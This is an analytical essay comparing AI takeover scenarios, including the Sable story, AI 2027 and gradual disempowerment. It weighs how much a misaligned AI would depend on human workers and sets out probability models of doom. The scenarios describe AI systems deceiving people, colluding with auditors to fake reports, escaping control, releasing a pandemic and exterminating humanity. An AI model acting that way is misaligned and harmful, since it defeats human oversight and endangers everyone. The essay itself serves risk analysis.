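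Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population is dead. So many jobs are unfilled that nobody resists automation any more. A year later the cancers return, and factories start making humanoid robots to replace dead workers. The remaining people, whose numbers keep falling, run the world's infrastructure alongside the machines.

Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable learns enough about its own workings to improve itself without changing its goals. It rapidly becomes a superintelligence and develops nanotechnology in about a week. Its molecular factories might double every hour. At that rate, a millionth of a gram of them would become a million tonnes in 60 hours, if energy and materials allowed. Yudkowsky and Soares think Sable probably kills the remaining people deliberately. If it doesn't, they die when its reactors boil the oceans or its solar collectors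 block the sunlight.

In this story, people stop being useful one job at a time, and medicine gives Sable some control over when they die. In principle, it can keep a chip engineer alive until a robot has learned the engineer's job. This is a cleverer way to deal with the need for humans than having everyone die suddenly, but it depends on a badly damaged economy continuing to make very complicated things. Covid-19 killed well under 1% of the world's population, yet the disruption that came with it contributed to a chip shortage that lasted about two years.

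The number of robots needed is also a difficulty. The world has about 3.6 billion workers, so losing a tenth would leave 360 million jobs empty. Even at the rate in *AI 2027*, a million robots a month, filling them one for one would take 30 years. Sable wouldn't have to fill most of them, since software can do office work and an AI doesn't need restaurants. If 50 million people worked in the AI production stack and a tenth of them died, Sable would need at most 5 million robots, and fewer if each did more than one person's work. But this estimate assumes the stack can survive while the economy around it decays, which Collier doubted when Cotra and Lee discussed how small an AI's industry could be.

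Yudkowsky and Soares might not see Sable's reliance on people as a problem. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of events. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and skipped straight to superintelligence. Sable would then have needed people at most to help build its first molecular machines. They therefore treat the human workforce as optional, but not the ending, which the website If Anyone Builds It calls their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible".

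The plot therefore depends on Sable's last step, from robots and nuclear reactors to molecular factories in a week. Critics say such premises are poorly supported. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, her review of the book, complains that it is full of "premises that aren't fully explained". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that arguments of this kind can't be proved wrong. If Yudkowsky and Soares predict only the ending, no earlier event can count against their prediction.

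Their reply is an analogy with Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat. You can predict that you will lose to it even though you can't predict its moves. This holds when both sides start with the same pieces. A strong player can beat a much better one who starts without the queen and both rooks, and an AI with no factories or hands of its own also has a handicap. Nobody knows how large this handicap is, or how much intelligence would make up for it. The analogy supports confidence that the AI would win only once it has enough physical power to play on equal terms, and how it would get that power is disputed.

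AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes two other changes, which make Sable more like today's language models in a video adaptation. Sable now reasons in text and runs as many separate copies, instead of as one mind spread over 200,000 GPUs. The adapters argue that a dangerous situation might not require a major breakthrough in how AI works. These changes make the beginning of the story easier to believe, but not the robots or the nanotechnology.

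Yudkowsky and Soares also say, in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, that it doesn't really matter whether one AI or a group of them carries out the plan. That may be right about the final outcome if the group cooperates, but the presence of rivals affects how long an AI can safely rely on people. Sable starts the pandemic because it fears rivals. Without that fear, it could have kept everyone healthy and working until its robots were ready.

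### The scenarios compared

The last row of the table describes the gradual disempowerment scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, in which no AI has to seize anything. The times in the table come from the stories and are not forecasts.

| Scenario | Human help needed to seize power | Human labour needed afterwards | Route to self-sufficiency | Time taken | Fate of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
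| Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story | One helper, plus laboratory staff and couriers doing their usual jobs | None | Nanotechnology | Perhaps a few weeks | Extinction |
| Bostrom's four phases | Programmers at first, then people who act as the AI's hands | Little or none | Nanotechnology or something similar | No overall timetable; the final construction may take days or weeks | Probable extinction, through attack or loss of habitat |
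| Turchin's captured country | Human figureheads and their supporters in one country | Workers in that country, until robots replace them | Robots that build robots | Around a year to build the robots | Extinction |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Officials and executives who trust the AI | Builders, factory workers and suppliers, for about 18 months | A robot industry that two governments support | Two and a half years from loss of control to extinction | Extinction, with brain scans in storage |
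| Sable | Customers, hired and deceived helpers, criminals | A shrinking workforce, for about two years | Humanoid robots, then nanotechnology | A little over three years | Extinction |
| Gradual disempowerment | None, because people hand over power themselves | Less and less | Companies and governments automate to save money | Years or decades | Permanent loss of influence, possibly extinction |

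## How are scenarios compared, and how much can they show?

A takeover story can be detailed and consistent and still be very unlikely. *AI 2027*, the Sable story and the older nanotechnology story also differ in so many ways that comparing them plot by plot is confusing. Researchers have tried sorting scenarios by a few variables, arranging them as branches, breaking them into steps and putting numbers on them. These methods treat an AI's dependence on people very differently, and some leave it out.

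### Sorting scenarios by their assumptions

Three variables distinguish most scenarios: how suddenly AI improves, whether one AI system or many take control, and how the systems come to have the wrong goals. An AI is outer-misaligned if its developers train it on an objective that doesn't capture what they want, and it pursues that objective. It is inner-misaligned if it ends up with a goal other than the one they trained it on. The table sorts seven scenarios that researchers were discussing in 2021.

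| Scenario | What happens | Speed | AI systems | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | An AI quickly becomes superintelligent and takes over | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | AI systems divide the world's industries among themselves | Fast | Several | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | AI systems pursue measurable targets and people gradually lose control | Slow | Many | Outer |
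| Another (outer) alignment failure story | AI systems make the world look good, then seize the sensors | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Production Web | Automated companies maximise output and use up what people need | Slow | Many | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | AI systems behave well until a crisis lets them escape control | Slow | Many | Inner |
| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | One project slowly gains an unbeatable lead | Slow | One | Either |

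Fast scenarios depend mainly on what the AI can do. The AI starts with almost nothing and gains a decisive advantage before anyone can respond, so competition between companies matters only in explaining why somebody built it. In slow scenarios, people have years to respond, so these scenarios need a reason why people keep using dangerous systems. The usual reason is that companies and countries that hold back fall behind their competitors. The AI can then be much less powerful, since people have already given it factories and drones. In general, the weaker the competition and the better people's decisions, the more capable an AI has to be to take over.

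Slow scenarios also depend on how well people can fix misbehaviour as it appears. In "Another (outer) alignment failure story", a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. Engineers can add sensors or penalise collusion, and work continues. There would be no takeover if such fixes always worked, but if they never did, worsening disasters might persuade governments to stop. A slow takeover is therefore easiest to believe if the fixes work for years and then fail once AI is much more powerful.

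None of these variables records whether the AI still needs people. The table would describe a single, fast, inner-misaligned AI in the same way whether it had nanotechnology or governed several billion human workers. The omission matters most in part 2 of "What failure looks like", where people lose control during a cascade of failures in automated systems. Such a cascade could also black out the data centres. Anyone using the table to judge such a scenario should add a column for how much human labour the AI needs when people can no longer stop it.

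The best-known scenarios also don't cover everything that could happen. In a survey, researchers in AI safety and governance estimated that "brain in a box" and the two parts of "What failure looks like" would account for only about half of existential catastrophes from AI.

### Branch points

Instead of sorting finished stories, Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, looks for the obstacles that would send events towards one outcome or another. The paper, a translation of a Japanese article from 2018, has four outcomes:

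- Singleton: one superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, meaning that it has an effective answer to anything its opponents could do.
- Multipolar: an AI could gain such an advantage, but treaties or rivals prevent it.
- Ecosystem: no AI can get that far, but many interdependent systems do so much of society's work that nobody can switch them off.
- Upper bound: AI designed by people stays below human level and can't act without human instructions.

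Which outcome occurs depends on six constraints, all of which a singleton has to overcome or avoid. They concern an AI's autonomy, its ability to redesign itself, the energy computing requires, the time needed to improve hardware, the difficulty of staying ahead of rivals, and signal delays over long distances.

The hardware constraint matters most for an AI that wants to do without people. As Yamakawa also noted, faster computers speed up physical experiments less than they speed up software research. Takahashi explains that simulation often doesn't help, because simulating the basic properties of a material in enough detail usually takes longer than the real process.

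Staying ahead of rivals is also hard, because many prediction problems grow in difficulty so quickly that a large increase in computing power brings only a small improvement. But a lucky lead can become permanent if the leader turns it into a decisive advantage before the others catch up. Building robots would rarely be enough to do this. If the leader's robot industry doubled every year and rivals caught up in six months, it would grow by only about 41% before they did. An AI with a short lead would need to take over other people's factories or win without building many new ones.

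Two of the outcomes involve dependence, but neither involves AI needing power workers and chip engineers. In the upper-bound outcome, AI depends on people for instructions, a dependence that looks much less likely to last than it did in 2018. In the ecosystem outcome, people depend on AI. The scenarios could also branch on whether machines can maintain and replace their own hardware. If they can't, even a singleton has to keep a human workforce alive.

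### Pathways and barriers

Sienicki and Sienicki divide a catastrophe into steps and ask what could stop it at each one. In their main example, a dangerous process involving AI has real-world effects, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, and a civilisation-wide catastrophe follows. The outcome is existential only if preservation and recovery then fail too. Each step needs its own evidence. For example, proof that an AI could black out a city would not show that the blackout would spread across the world, let alone that nobody would survive it.

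An AI's need for people can be a barrier at two of these links. Suppose an AI attacks while people still run its power stations. The workers might cut its power, which would be a successful intervention. If they failed and society collapsed, the AI would lose power anyway, perhaps before it could reach the survivors. This second barrier is why RAND requires that the AI be able to run without human maintainers.

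Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment as a separate pathway. Neither barrier does much to prevent it, because an AI can disempower people without losing its workforce.

Blocking one link lowers the risk from one pathway, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn that other pathways may stay open and that several barriers may share a weakness. Good maintenance robots, for example, would weaken two barriers at once by replacing the workers who could cut the power and by keeping the machines running through a collapse.

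Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate a probability of extinction. They write an equation for the gap between what AI can do and what society can control, but say that neither quantity has an agreed measure and that the equation is only shorthand. The lack of numerical estimates makes their method hard to use for choosing between policies, but it avoids making guesses look precise.

### An economic model of doom

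Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, do use numbers. Their model begins with four probabilities, each of which assumes that the events before it have happened:

- *p*₁: AI arrives that can do every economically valuable task better than people.
- *p*₂: this AI takes over the most important decisions.
- *p*₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- *p*₄: its goals are good at first, but it can't correct them when circumstances change or it learns that they are causing harm.

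Doom, which includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, can happen through bad goals at the start or through good goals that go wrong later:

*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Setting them at 100%, 30%, 30% and 50% gives almost the same total, even though powerful AI is then certain and takeover is unlikely. Growiec and Prettner chose sets of values to match well-known people's published estimates of doom, and they know of no survey that has asked experts for the four numbers separately. The formula is therefore useful for finding out what two people disagree about, but not for deciding who is right.

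The second half of the model deals with how much risk would be worth taking. An imaginary planner who wants the best for humanity chooses between two futures. In one, AI does not take over and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI runs the economy and consumption grows by perhaps 30% a year, but the AI may kill everyone immediately.

The answer depends mostly on θ, the model's parameter for how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off. When θ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good life can get, so even enormous growth adds little. With θ at 1.5 and the future discounted at 3% a year, the planner would accept an extinction risk of at most 0.28%. With θ at 1, the limit is 45%, but the planner would still give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which fit most estimates of how individuals treat risk,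 and conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety.

The 0.28% figure also depends on how far above subsistence people live today. In the model, life has zero value when consumption equals 1, which Growiec and Prettner interpret as the minimum needed to survive. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 on this scale, but no population's average standard of living is 47,000 times subsistence. If it were 100 times subsistence, the same equations would give a limit of about 6%. That is still below the 10–25% risk that the heads of several AI companies have mentioned, so there is still a case for spending more on safety, but the claim that almost no risk is acceptable is much weaker.

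The calculation barely accounts for AI's dependence on humans. The general version of the model includes human physical labour, but Growiec and Prettner drop it before analysing the scenarios and assume that energy and hardware are plentiful. A misaligned AI then causes extinction at the moment of takeover, which is when, according to Heninger's argument, it has the most reason to wait. In one scenario, humans depend on the AI instead, and can't operate the machines it has built when it stops working.

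Including the AI's need for human workers might change the kind of doom more than its probability. Suppose all four probabilities are 50%, and half of the takeovers by an AI with bad goals happen while it still needs people and keeps them alive. The probability of immediate extinction from such a takeover then falls from 12.5% to 6.25%. But if the survivors never regain control, the total probability of doom stays at 19%.

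### Multiplying the steps

The same arithmetic applies to any scenario made of steps. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a route to takeover has five steps, and that each has a 60% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of completing the route is

0.6⁵ ≈ 7.8%.

Every step is more likely than not, but the whole route is unlikely. If there are three such routes and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

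1 − (1 − 0.078)³ ≈ 21.6%.

Real routes are seldom independent. If the three routes shared their first three steps, for example because they all required the same misaligned AI to escape the same safeguards, the total would fall to 15.9%.

Shared causes can also raise the total. Suppose the five steps are running power stations, repairing data centres, making chips, building robots and holding off human resistance, all of which would be easier with excellent robots. There is a 50% chance that such robots exist, and each step has a 90% chance of success with them and a 30% chance without them. Considered separately, each step has a 60% chance, as before. But the chance of completing all five is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, or about 30%, nearly four times the earlier figure. With three such routes, all depending on the same robots, the chance that at least one succeeds is 47%.

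People make two opposite errors with chains like these. The first is to find a story more believable because it is detailed. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked others about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. In the same way, a month-by-month takeover plot with named AI systems feels more plausible than the bare claim that AI might take over, even though it is less likely because every added detail must also come true.

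The opposite error is to divide an event into many steps, give each a moderate probability and multiply the probabilities to get a figure close to zero. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage made his overall chance about 2%, and he went on to win. One surprise doesn't prove an estimate wrong, but the stages were clearly connected, since a candidate who had survived the first four was much stronger than he had looked at the beginning.

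In his 2022 report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith assigned probabilities of 40% to 95% to six steps and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The AI's dependence on people has to be counted within the step in which misaligned systems gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently, because it has no step of its own.

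An AI's need for human workers can lead to either error. A storyteller can make the plot seem smoother by leaving out who would run the power stations. A sceptic can list ten industries that an AI would have to automate, give it a 70% chance with each, and conclude that it has less than a 3% chance of managing them all. That figure is too low if one kind of general-purpose robot could learn most of the jobs, but it may be fair if each industry depends on its own unwritten knowledge, as Lee suspects of chip-making. The sceptic's estimate therefore depends on the question about robots on which Lee and Cotra disagree.

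### Where optimists and pessimists part

It helps to know which steps people disagree about. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used three language models to extract guests' arguments from 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Two models worked independently and the third combined their results. The models broke each argument into premises, which could be claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions or value judgements, and filled in premises the speaker had left unstated.

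On existential risk, the models identified 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic conclusions. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one gave 1,118 pairs, of which 1,072 contained a real disagreement. The models then searched for the earliest premise where the two sides conflicted in each disagreement. For example, Yann LeCun held that people can control an AI's behaviour through its design, while Roman Yampolskiy held that controlling a superintelligence is impossible.

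Optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about how AI will behave, and rarely about what is good. Truong and colleagues trace the dispute to whether designers can determine what an advanced AI does or whether it will develop properties nobody anticipated. In a revised analysis of several thousand pairs, 40% of the original points of conflict were claims about causes, 26% were forecasts, 19% were claims about present facts, and 11% were value judgements.

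The pairs are not fully independent, because each conclusion appears in many of them. Podcast guests are also an unusual group, and about 88% of these guests were men. Still, the result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to settle the argument, because evidence can change beliefs about causes more easily than it can change values.

The guests rarely drew conclusions about AI's physical needs. Of the 3,215 topic labels that the revised analysis assigned to their conclusions, 209 were for existential risk, one was for physical fabrication and self-replication, and one was for limits on hardware and computing infrastructure. Some guests may still have mentioned power stations or factories while arguing about something else.

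An optimist could reasonably argue that an AI which can't sustain itself can't cause human extinction. Evidence about robots, grids and chip factories bears directly on this causal claim. The claim isn't true in general, since even Heninger accepts that "murder-suicide" is possible, where an AI kills the humans it depends on and then fails itself. But it is much stronger for catastrophes that leave survivors, because an AI without electricity couldn't hunt them down.
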